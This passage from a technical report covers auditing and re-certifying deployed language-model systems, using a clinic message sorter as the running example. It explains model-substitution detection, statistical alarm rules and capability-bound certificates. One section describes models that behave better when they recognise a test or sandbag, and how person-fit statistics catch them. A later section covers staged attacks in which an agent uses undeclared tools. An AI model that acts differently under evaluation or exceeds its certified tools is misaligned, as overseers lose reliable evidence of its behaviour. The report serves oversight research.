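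Afrin and Shihab found that the difference between the two subjects in the share of correct answers was only weakly related to whether the adjustment helped, so a small difference is not a good reason to trust the adjustment. The correlation was 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from the other, and neither was clearly different from zero.

For example, suppose a judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. These probabilities are exactly right in the first subject, but in the second, 75% of the low-rated answers and 25% of the high-rated ones are correct. Half the answers in each subject are correct, so the difference is zero, but every probability in the second subject is off by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new subject without labels from it.

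A few labels from the new subject helped. An adjustment from another subject made the judge's probabilities worse than no adjustment in 34% of cases with Platt scaling and 13% with temperature scaling, two common methods. With 16 labels from the new subject, these shares fell to 12% and 9%. The abstract exaggerates the benefit by comparing the 34% for Platt scaling with the 9% for temperature scaling. Each subject had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy.

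Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test to prove that an adjustment had failed. It detected no failures with 256 or fewer labels, and only 13% of failures with 1,024. For the clinic, a few dozen labelled messages about children would be more useful than any calculation based on adults' messages.

**Adding prompts from adjacent domains** shows how the sorter would handle messages outside its certified domain. The tester could include 100 messages about children, 50 in other languages and 50 invoices. The correct response to all of these is to leave the message unsorted for a nurse, so clinicians don't need to agree on an urgency level. The tester should report this result separately, because a sorter that left everything unsorted would get a perfect score on these prompts. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether parents are using the sorter.

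**Classifying the topic of incoming messages** covers all the traffic without expert labels. As with the monitor's alarms, the total can show a trend even when many individual classifications are wrong, as long as the classifier's error rates stay roughly the same. With the error rates found in *Agentic Clustering*, if messages about children rose from 2% to 10% of the traffic, the number the classifier marked as being about children would rise from about 38 to about 108 in every 1,000.

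The clinic could also watch the share of messages that the sorter labels urgent, which costs nothing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a shift in a measure like this doesn't by itself show that performance has declined.

### Other causes of a lower score

If reference accuracy falls, the tester has to find out why, and the cause may be the prompts. Suppose clinicians are evenly split between "soon" and "routine" on some borderline messages, so the sorter matches the official label on those messages only half the time. If the old set has eight such messages and the new one has 24, the expected score drops from 188 to about 181, even though the sorter hasn't changed.

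Labels can also go out of date when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, which the review calls concept drift. For example, the clinic might start treating every mention of a new infection as urgent. The sorter would still give the old answers, and these would still match the old labels in the reference set. The score would stay high until clinicians relabelled the messages, then drop at once, perhaps months after the problem began.

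Changes to the system are the other main cause. The provider may install a new model version or reword the instructions, and Lei and colleagues found that even one added reminder can change a model's behaviour greatly. The software around the model may also fail. If a website update cuts off every message after 500 characters, the sorter may not receive the sentence about chest pain. A tester who sends prompts directly to the model would miss this fault, so the test should use the same website form that patients use.

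The tester can separate many of these causes with a few checks. Running the same prompts again shows whether the drop was random. Comparing the running system's files with the digests in the certificate shows whether anyone changed them. If the provider has kept the certified version, the tester can also run the new prompts on that. If both versions score 90%, the new prompts are probably harder, but if the old version scores 94%, something in the system has probably changed. The tester can't do this last check if another company hosts the model and has retired the old version.

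### Detecting a substituted model

A company that resells access to language models can save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, for which the model reliably repeats an answer that other models often don't give. For instance, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be true, because the test measures only whether it stays the same. Common facts are less useful because most models answer them correctly, and very obscure ones are less useful because a single model may give a different answer each time.

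The test has three steps:

1. The auditor gets the genuine model to propose hundreds of numerical facts, then asks about each one under different settings and keeps those with stable answers.
2. The auditor asks the genuine model again and counts the mismatches. From this count, a standard formula gives a cautious upper limit on the model's normal mismatch rate, at 99% confidence.
3. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service. If a model at that upper limit would produce so many mismatches less than 5% of the time, the auditor reports a different model.

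The auditor had 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the second step, about three answers didn't match, a rate of 1.3% with an upper limit of about 4.4%. Under the rule in the third step, the auditor reports a different model if there are at least 16 mismatches. One reseller's version had 30 (13.4%), so it failed by a wide margin.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. New question sets for 28 models in September 2026 also produced no false alarms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67, not counting preparation of the questions.

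The method has several gaps:

- It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, which may know the weaker model's facts too.
- It raised no alarm for any of nine services running compressed versions of the genuine model. McNemar's test, applied question by question, did find differences in four of them.
- If a reseller diverts only some requests, the share has to be fairly large. Two rounds of testing caught 95% of cases only when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model in a similar class.
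- The genuine model can change. After 179 days, GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so the auditor needs to refresh the questions.

In the field, the test flagged 12 of 42 services on 11 reselling platforms. Fang and colleagues treat these results as grounds for further investigation, because a mismatch doesn't show what caused it.

Fang and colleagues designed KBF to ignore differences in system prompts and settings, and it worked equally well when the model had instructions for medical triage. This is its main strength, but for a certificate it is also a weakness, because KBF would probably miss a change in the clinic's own instructions, which can matter as much as a change of model. KBF also needs free-text answers, and the sorter gives only three labels, so the auditor would have to question the underlying model directly. KBF can show that the certificate no longer describes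 the system, but a different model may sort messages just as well as the certified one, so the auditor still needs reference prompts to find out whether the sorter has got worse.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* suits the sorter better. It uses "border inputs", for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs. Even a slight change in the model can alter how often each output appears. The clinic could keep a separate set of a few dozen messages that fall on the border between "soon" and "routine" and track how often the sorter gives each label. Such messages make accuracy hard to measure, but they are useful here because nobody has to decide which label is right.

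### Response patterns that suggest special behaviour in tests

A system might also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warned. It might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. For a certificate, the bigger danger is a system that behaves better in tests than in use.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such behaviour with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is:

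P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

A system with ability 1 should get an easy question (a = 1.5, b = −2) right 99% of the time and a hard one (a = 1.5, b = 2) right 18% of the time. The chance that it passes the easy question and fails the hard one is 81%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is suspicious. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely the whole pattern of answers is.

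To estimate the difficulties, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 models on eight sets of safety questions, which tested behavior such as refusing harmful requests and telling the truth. They then gave some models a system prompt saying that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some of these models received it for every question, some only for the type of harmful request they normally handled worst, and some only for questions containing a trigger phrase. This setup imitates a system that looks safer in a test than it is in use.

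The person-fit statistic caught 90% of the cases limited to one type of request and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the models that were more cautious on every question, because their answers looked like those of a naturally cautious model. Comparing each model's estimated ability with its past results caught 84% of these. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case.

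The threshold for person-fit also flags 10% of ordinary models, so if one system in 100 behaved differently when tested, only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed an instruction, not models trained to escape detection, which could be harder to catch.

The clinic's certification body would first have to estimate how hard each reference message is, which takes answers from many models. To keep the messages secret, it could run models with downloadable weights on its own computers instead of sending the messages to dozens of companies. Comparing the sorter with its own past results takes less preparation and catches the cases that person-fit mostly misses.

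### Leaked prompts and recognisable tests

A secret test set becomes less secret with each use, because the provider or the company hosting the model receives the prompts and could store them and train on them, even by accident. Even if the prompts don't leak this way, a provider that keeps adjusting its system until it scores well on them will improve the score more than the system. Replacing the prompts takes a lot of work, though. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that good labelled medical data are so hard to collect that manufacturers naturally want to reuse their test sets.

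One remedy is to test in an isolated environment. NIST (2026) has begun a voluntary programme of this kind, in which researchers submit models for testing on data they can't see. This protects the data, but it tests a submitted copy of the model, and a certificate has to cover the system the clinic is running.

For a running system, the tester can use both old and new messages. The old ones allow direct comparison with earlier results, and the new ones help reveal leaks. If the sorter gets 98 of 100 old messages right but only 88 of 100 equally difficult new ones, a leak is a likely explanation. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the old messages less than 1% of the time.

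Even with new prompts, a system may recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones in their internal activity. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

More realistic tests produce fewer signs of test awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary traffic, handmade tests and simulated traffic. Handmade tests of alignment produced signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as ordinary traffic did, while the rates for simulated traffic were within 2.6 times those for ordinary traffic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some tests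 may always be recognisable because they involve dangerous situations that models rarely meet in practice. The clinic's reference prompts avoid this problem because they are real messages about coughs and prescriptions.

The certification body can check whether the wording of the clinic's reference messages reveals that they are tests by using the method of *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which shows models records of tests and of real use and asks which are which. If a model does no better than chance at telling the reference messages from ordinary ones, the wording probably doesn't reveal the test.

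The way the messages arrive might still reveal the test, however. If 200 messages come from one account at three in the morning, simple software could detect the test and send them to a better model. To prevent similar special treatment, the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, tells laboratories to test proficiency samples alongside patients' specimens and the same number of times. The clinic's tester should likewise send the reference messages through the patients' website, from several accounts and over several days. The software should remove them after the sorter has labelled them, so that no nurse spends time on an invented emergency.

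The labelled live sample provides another check. If the sorter gets 94% of the reference messages right but only 86% of real messages from adults about their own health, either the reference set no longer represents the clinic's patients or the system behaves differently on test messages than on real ones. Testing the system on a new reference set drawn from recent messages would help show which.

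## From a failed test to a domain-mismatch flag

If the clinic's sorter gets fewer than 180 of 200 reference messages right at any urgency level, the tester raises a domain-mismatch flag. The flag has to preserve the evidence, because the people who receive it didn't run the test and may still be looking for the cause months later.

### What the flag should record

Forms for reporting AI faults often don't collect enough detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Developers told them that a useful report includes the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

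English hospitals get fuller warnings. Since 2007, a unit at Imperial College London has written to hospital trusts with unexpectedly high death rates for a particular condition or procedure. Each letter gives the reason for the alert, the past year's admissions, deaths and expected deaths, and the probability that the alert arose by chance (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*). The national regulator receives a copy.

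A flag for the clinic could combine these details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Message sorter 2.3, with digests of the running files, tested through the clinic's website |
| Certificate entry | Minimum performance: accuracy above 90% at each level |
| Evidence | 200 new "soon" messages, 176 labelled correctly, with a list of the 24 errors |
| Size of the departure | 88% (95% confidence interval 83% to 92%), down from 94% at certification |
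| Probability by chance | About 0.1% if accuracy is still 94% |
| Time | 8–12 March 2027; the previous week's test was normal |
| Who was told | The clinic's manager, the provider and the certification body, with the time of each message |
| Earlier flags | None at this level |
| Cause | Unknown |

The provider needs to see some of the errors to repair the system, but the reference messages are secret. The certification body could release a few of the 24 and then retire them from the set.

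A flag can also come from the logs. If parents' messages reach the sorter, the flag lists "Patients" as the certificate entry and the messages as the evidence. If a nurse confirms that even one message is about a child, that proves out-of-domain use, even if most of the monitor's alarms are false, but it doesn't show how common such use is.

### What one flag proves

The procedure American drug makers follow after a failed laboratory test would suit the clinic. Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a manufacturer doesn't necessarily have to reject a batch because of one failed result. The laboratory first looks for a mistake in the measurement. If it finds none, the manufacturer investigates production. The manufacturer sets the maximum number of retests in advance and keeps every result.

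FDA objects to "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes. The clinic could easily do this. A sorter whose accuracy has dropped to 90% at one level still passes that level's test 56% of the time, so it would pass at least one of three tests 91% of the time. Averaging the flagged score of 176 with a later score of 188 would also hide the failure, because the result is 182.

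The hospital alerts show how varied the causes can be. The regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases and problems with how staff coded patients' records in 50%, and many cases had both. In 25%, they thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes. These figures may understate the problems, since the hospitals were judging their own care.

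The strength of a flag as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the sorter has got worse than when it hasn't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the ratio of these two probabilities to measure the evidence from safety tests. At one urgency level, the chance of a flag is 44% if accuracy has dropped to 90% and 0.93% if it is still 94%, so the ratio is about 47. If the clinic put the chance of such a drop at 2% before the test, one flag raises it to about 49%. A second flag, from a test on new messages, raises it to about 98%.

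### Counting flags over a year

Suppose the tester checks all three levels every week, with 200 new messages for each. The chance of at least one false flag is 2.8% a week. Over a year it is:

1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵² ≈ 77%

If every flag set off a full investigation, the clinic would probably have at least one needless investigation a year. A stricter rule would wait for two flags within four weeks. To find how often this happens by chance, first add up the ways in which k flags can fall at least four weeks apart:

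P(no two flags within four weeks) = Σ (k = 0 to 13) C(52 − 3(k − 1), k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ

With p = 0.028, the chance of a false alarm in a year is 10%. If both flags must concern the same urgency level, p is 0.0093 for each level, and the yearly chance of a false alarm across all three levels is about 4%.

The stricter rule is slower when the fault is real. If the affected level has a chance f of a flag each week, the average wait for two flags within four weeks is:

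1/f + 1 / (f × (1 − (1 − f)³))

The first term is the wait for one flag, and the second is the extra wait for two close enough together. After a drop to 90%, f is 0.44, so the average wait rises from 2.3 weeks to 5.0. After a drop to 92%, it rises from 8 weeks to 33. If the clinic kept the single-flag rule and added this one, it would still have all the original false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a similar problem with extra rules on factory control charts and offers cumulative sums as an alternative.

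### A running total

The counting rule treats a score of 180 as a clean pass and ignores how far a failing score falls below the limit. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", uses the whole score. For the clinic, it would compare two possibilities, that accuracy at one level is still 94% and that it has dropped to 90%:

1. For each correct label, the tester multiplies by 0.90/0.94 ≈ 0.957, and for each wrong label by 0.10/0.06 ≈ 1.667. The product for week n is Lₙ.
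2. The tester updates the running total: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).
3. If the total reaches 1,000, the tester raises an alarm.

The "max" in the second step resets any total below 1 to 1, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. The running test for monitor alarms had no such step, so the clinic had to restart it regularly.

In this example, no score is low enough to raise an ordinary flag:

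| Week | Correct labels out of 200 | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 182 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 181 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 180 | 10.9 | 246 |
| 5 | 181 | 6.3 | 1,540 |

If accuracy is still 94%, the average multiplier for each message is 0.94 × 0.957 + 0.06 × 1.667 = 1. This makes the multiplier an e-value, which is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that a total built this way takes at least 1,000 tests on average to raise a false alarm, or about 19 years of weekly tests at each level. A theorem in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm within m tests to m/1,000, which is 5.2% a year for each level. The actual chance here is about 1%.

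The table compares the three rules. It assumes that accuracy drops at only one level, and the figures for CUSUM are approximate.

| Rule | False alarm within a year | Weeks to detect a drop to 92% | To 90% | To 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 77% | 8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Two flags at the same level within four weeks | 4% | 33 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| CUSUM with an alarm at 1,000 | 3% | 16 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

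CUSUM is faster than the two-flag rule and raises about as many false alarms. Shin and colleagues recommend a variant that replaces max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) with Mₙ₋₁ + 1, because it never raises the alarm later at the same threshold and has the same guarantee. Both versions rely on the starting figure being correct. If the sorter's true accuracy was only 92% when the certification body tested it, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 16 weeks even though nothing had changed. The alarm would still be useful, since it would show that the original score was too high.

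### When repeated flags are the same evidence

These calculations assume new messages every week. That would require clinicians to label 31,200 messages a year, so a real clinic would probably reuse some.

Suppose the clinic sends the same 200 messages every week and the sorter always gives them the same labels. If 182 of those labels are correct, the CUSUM total grows by a factor of 3.6 each week and passes 1,000 in the sixth, although the sorter hasn't changed. With a true accuracy of 94%, about one in seven sets of 200 messages would produce 184 or fewer correct labels, which is enough to cause a false alarm within a year. Shin and colleagues don't require independent results, but they do require each new multiplier to average at most 1 given all the earlier results, and repeating the messages violates that condition.

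The same problem affects the two-flag rule. A set that failed last week will almost certainly fail again this week, whether the sorter has got worse or the messages were unusually hard. In Kaur's terms, the ratio for the second flag is close to 1, so the chance that the sorter has got worse stays near 49%.

Statisticians can estimate how much repeated answers are worth. If each prompt has m answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ, then N answers are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

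N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, put 350 prompts to eight model versions under three conditions. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 answers held only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. At the clinic, the correlation between repeated results for the same message would probably be much higher. If it were 0.9, eight weeks of the same 200 messages would give 1,600 labels, equivalent to only about 219 independent ones.

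Errors on different messages can also share a cause. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined. If 30 of the clinic's messages ask for repeat prescriptions, one misunderstood word could produce 30 errors. The tester should group errors by type and count repeated flags from the same messages as one flag until new messages confirm it.

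The hospital alerts give a practical reason for this caution. Hospitals reported problems with care in 75% of cases with a single alert, but only 52% of cases where alerts for the same condition recurred within a year. There were only 27 recurring cases, and the study doesn't explain the difference, but the result shows that a repeated alert isn't always stronger evidence of poor performance.

### Finding the cause

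The investigator should check the reference set first, because a mistake there would make the other checks misleading. Clinicians can relabel the 24 errors without seeing the earlier labels. They should also relabel some messages the sorter got right, because reviewing only the errors can raise its score but not lower it.

A score can fall because the standard it's measured against has changed. In Mohammed and Stevens's *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (2013), a hospital trust's ratio of actual to expected deaths rose from 99 to 118 in a year. When they plotted the two numbers separately, actual deaths were stable, so the rise came from a fall in expected deaths. The clinic could likewise plot the share of messages the sorter labels urgent and the share clinicians label urgent. If only the clinicians' share has risen, their standard may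 have changed, or patients may be sending urgent messages that the sorter doesn't recognise.

The investigator can then use three checks to separate the main causes:

| Check | Changed model | Changed setting | Changed traffic | Faulty reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send old messages through the website again | Labels change | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
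| Send them directly to the model with the certified settings | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
| Have clinicians label recent live messages | Accuracy is lower | Accuracy is lower | Errors are mostly in new kinds of message | Accuracy is normal |

**A changed setting** can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding product worse in spring 2026 while direct access to the models was unaffected. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. At first, their tests didn't reproduce users' complaints. The engineers found the third change by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The clinic's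 weekly test would usually miss a drop of that size.

**A changed model** may keep its old name, and according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, companies may also change the hardware or software behind a fixed version number. If a service reveals token probabilities, the paper's method can detect even a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* aims to detect any change, whether to the model's system prompt, training or compression. Neither method is enough to identify the cause, so the investigator still needs the second check in the table.

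Checking for changed traffic requires labelled live messages. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes warning only when a change in the inputs makes errors significantly more common. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks a running error rate. Tracking errors avoids warnings about harmless changes, but it would miss out-of-domain use that the sorter happened to handle well.

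A failed test may have more than one cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, each with different symptoms. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and 16% in the worst hour. After one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a tester who sends all 200 messages in one session could miss such a fault completely or greatly overestimate how often it occurs.

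### Graded triggers

Flags can call for different responses. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, human review and suspending a single feature. A graded scheme specifies in advance which response follows each result.

For example, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, wording each proposal in four ways, such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". A model's Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference between its highest and lowest rates of apparent support for the action across the four wordings. A model that scores below 0.20 (band A) may work alone with ordinary logging. From 0.20 to 0.49 (band B), a person reviews its judgements in high-risk subjects. At 0.50 or above (band C), a person must confirm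 every judgement.

Elkins and Chun present these bands as illustrative internal triggers, not regulatory cut-offs. They drew the boundaries where their 16 models happened to separate. They would want tests on new data, consultation and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error before any regulator used the bands. The measurements are also uncertain, because human readers rejected 39 of 102 answers that the automatic measure had counted as support.

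They also advise assigning bands by confidence interval. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18, which is in band A, but its interval ran from 0.03 to 0.36, well into band B. Phi-4-mini scored 0.86, and its whole interval was in band C.

The limit for band A drops to 0.10 for financial, business and military questions, partly because models were more sensitive to wording there than on medical questions. This reason is weak, because greater sensitivity already raises the score, and each subject had only two dilemmas. A stricter limit would make more sense where a wrong answer does more harm.

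The clinic could use its own bands for each urgency level. A score of 172 to 179 would start an investigation. At 171 or below, the whole 95% confidence interval is under 90%, so the tester would also call the clinic the same day. Nurses would then read messages in order of arrival until someone found the cause. The clinic could respond the same way to any heart-attack message that the sorter labels "routine", even if the week's score is 199.

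## When a system does more than it was certified to do

Scores and error counts can't show that a system has gained new powers. Suppose the clinic's IT staff give the sorter access to the appointment calendar. It now books a same-day slot for each request it labels "urgent", a slot within the week for "soon" and a later one for "routine". The reference score stays at 94%, or may rise to 97% if the provider installs a stronger model at the same time, so neither score triggers a flag.

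Patients could still be worse off. Suppose 100 of them ask for an appointment each day. At 94% accuracy, the original sorter mislabels six requests a day. If nurses correct nine in ten of these in time, about three wrong labels affect patients in a five-day week. At 97% accuracy there are only three wrong labels a day, but each becomes a booking before a nurse has read the message, so 15 a week affect patients, five times as many as before.

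The certification body tested a sorter that advises nurses, so its evidence doesn't cover one that acts alone. Certification therefore needs a separate rule for systems that do more than they were certified to do, and that rule must apply even to a system with a high reference score.

### Comparing the tools with the certified list

The most direct check compares the tools a system has today with the ones the certification body approved. For this purpose, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a "capability-bound certificate". It extends the standard format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and it has ten parts:

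cert = (id, id_parent, pk, μ, σ, κ, ρ, t_start, t_end, sig)

- id and id_parent identify the agent and the issuer directly above it, and pk is the agent's public key, which others use to verify its signature.
- μ gives the model's provider, name and version.
- σ, the "skills manifest", lists every tool with its identifier, version, code hash and permissions. A hash is the same kind of code as the digests in the clinic's record.
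- κ sets limits, such as which models the agent may use and how far it may delegate work to other agents.
- ρ states how closely the agent's answers should match if someone runs the same input again.
- t_start and t_end are the dates of validity, and sig is the issuer's signature.

The software calculates one hash for the certified list of tools and another for the list at the present time, t:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical(σ))

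H(t) = SHA-256(canonical(tools at time t))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. "Canonical" means that the software first puts the list into a fixed order and format, so rearranging the same tools does not change the hash. The agent gets access to protected resources only if H(t) = H_cert. The software also verifies the signatures, applies the limits in κ and checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

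Adding a booking tool to the sorter's two certified tools changes the hash, and the sorter loses access to everything, including the messages. This is stricter than the A2AS permission file, which would block only the booking.

Zhou tested the scheme on a research assistant with five agents that called real Claude models. In 90 normal runs, with 630 tool calls, the scheme raised no false alarms and added about 10 milliseconds to a task that took a minute. It also detected all seven staged attacks. In one, an agent acquired a tool that wasn't on its list. In another, an agent with a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 ran Claude Haiku 4.5. OAuth, a common authorisation protocol, and OpenTelemetry, a common logging system, detected none of the seven attacks.

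Zhou chose attacks that the scheme's checks could address, so the results show that the checks work as intended but don't show that they would stop an inventive attacker. The normal runs also don't show how often a routine tool update would lock an agent out.

### What a matching hash can't rule out

A matching hash shows that the list is the same, but the system may still be able to do new things. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public name, version and interface. The company that runs the tool can change how it works without changing any of these.

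Tools that run code are harder to control, because even a correctly listed one can do almost anything a computer can. If the certification body had approved one for the sorter, perhaps to tidy up patients' tables of blood-pressure readings, the sorter might use it to reach the calendar without any change to the list. Zhou suggests either confining these tools to an isolated environment or monitoring them while they run, but the clinic would do better not to have one.

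The certificate also has no field for the system's instructions, and new instructions can change how a system uses its existing tools. The clinic's own record makes up for this by including a separate digest of the instructions.

The clinic could also bypass the check by accident. The IT staff could set up the calendar software to read the sorter's labels and book the slots itself, instead of giving the sorter a booking tool. The sorter's model, two tools and hash would stay the same, but its labels would now change appointments. An auditor therefore needs a list of every tool the sorter can use and every program that reads its labels.

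Zhou proposes finding hidden changes by rerunning recorded inputs through the declared model and comparing the answers. This works best with models that consistently give the same answer to the same input. With the randomness setting at zero, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of characters on average, while those from Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%, not far above the 11.4% for answers from different models. For the clinic's sorter, matching labels are weak evidence that the model hasn't changed, because two competent models would give most messages the same label.

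### Levels of autonomy

A system can gain autonomy without any change to its software. The clinic's certificate requires a nurse to read every message on the day it arrives. If the clinic lets "routine" messages wait until Friday, the sorter's label determines who waits, even though every file still matches its digest.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels according to the user's role. The table applies them to booking at the clinic.

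| Level | User's role | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A receptionist makes the bookings and asks the system for help when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | The receptionist and the system divide the bookings, and the receptionist can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans the day and asks the receptionist for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The system chooses the slots, and the receptionist approves them |
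| 5 | Observer | The system books alone, and staff can only watch or switch it off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer gives an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The body then runs its own tests. A developer who later changes the agent or its environment has to renew the certificate through the same procedure, though a minor update may go through faster. One change the paper gives as requiring renewal is the addition of a tool that can alter a database, which is close to what happened at the clinic.

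The proposed test of autonomy can underrate an agent that acts independently but makes mistakes. The agent first works alone, and it counts as level 5 if it completes enough tasks. If it fails, the tester gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent that never asked for approval but often booked the wrong slot could get a lower level than a competent agent that acted just as independently. For the clinic, a better test would count the bookings the system made without approval, whether or not they were correct.

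Even an accurate level describes only the agent's design, and people may not use the agent as intended. If the receptionist approves every booking without reading it, level 4 becomes level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent such rubber-stamping. The clinic could find some evidence of it in the approval log, such as 50 bookings approved in a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check them properly.

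### Re-examining only what a change affects

Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be slow. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes re-examining only the claims that a change affects. The method distinguishes between evidence that is still valid and evidence that still applies. A piece of evidence, e, counts at time t only if both conditions hold:

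χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here ∧ means "and", and Xₜ is the current state of the system and its surroundings. The method works as follows:

1. A map of dependencies links each piece of evidence to the components and conditions it depends on, and to the claims it supports.
2. When something changes, the software follows the links and re-examines only the evidence and claims they lead to.
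3. A policy uses the claims that still have support to determine what the system may do. This can never exceed a ceiling that the responsible person has set.
4. If the system's authority changes, a version number called the "authority epoch" goes up. Software at the point of action can then reject anything approved under an earlier number.

Suppose the provider replaces the sorter's model. The score of 188 out of 200 is still a true record of how the old model did, but it no longer supports the claim that the sorter is accurate. The finding that the sorter has no calendar password still applies, because it never depended on the model. The tester has to repeat the accuracy test but not the password check.

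If the IT staff add a booking tool, the software blocks the sorter from using it because booking is above the ceiling. This holds however well the sorter can book, since a new ability never raises the ceiling. If the clinic had allowed bookings and then stopped them at 9:05, software could use the version number to reject a booking approved at 9:00 that was still in a queue.

Shajari built a prototype around an AI trading system with a simulated broker. The prototype allowed an order for Nvidia shares but blocked an order for options and a type of trade that nobody had declared. It reduced the agent's authority when the model was replaced. It also did so when the market differed from the one in the evidence, even though the agent hadn't changed, and restored that authority when normal conditions returned. These were controlled software tests in a single field, and they didn't include an agent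 that learns new skills while in use.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to record the dependencies. The accuracy result, for example, depends on the website delivering whole messages. If nobody had recorded this, a website update that cut every message short wouldn't trigger a new test. Shajari leaves finding missing links and unknown changes to future research, so the clinic would still need its regular reference tests.

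### Testing for abilities nobody declared

Tool lists, autonomy cases and dependency maps all start from what someone has written down. To find anything undocumented, a tester has to try to make the deployed system do things outside its job. Testing the model alone would reveal little, because a general-purpose model could always draft a reply or suggest a dose. The certification body needs to know whether the system around the model lets it use those abilities.

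For the clinic, a tester could use invented patient accounts to send messages such as "Please book me in for Tuesday at ten" or "Reply with the right dose for my son". The tester would check the calendar, the outgoing mail and the patient records as well as the label, since the system could make a booking and still label the message "routine". The tester should repeat this after every change of model, because a stronger model may use a permission that the old one never used.

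One unexpected booking proves that the system can book, but a test that produces none doesn't prove that it can't. If 200 attempts produce no bookings, the zero-failure bound gives 99% confidence only that fewer than 2.3% of such messages would cause one. At a clinic that receives 200 such messages a day, that could still mean four or five bookings daily. The bound also applies only to messages like the ones the tester thought of.

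### When the law treats a changed system as new

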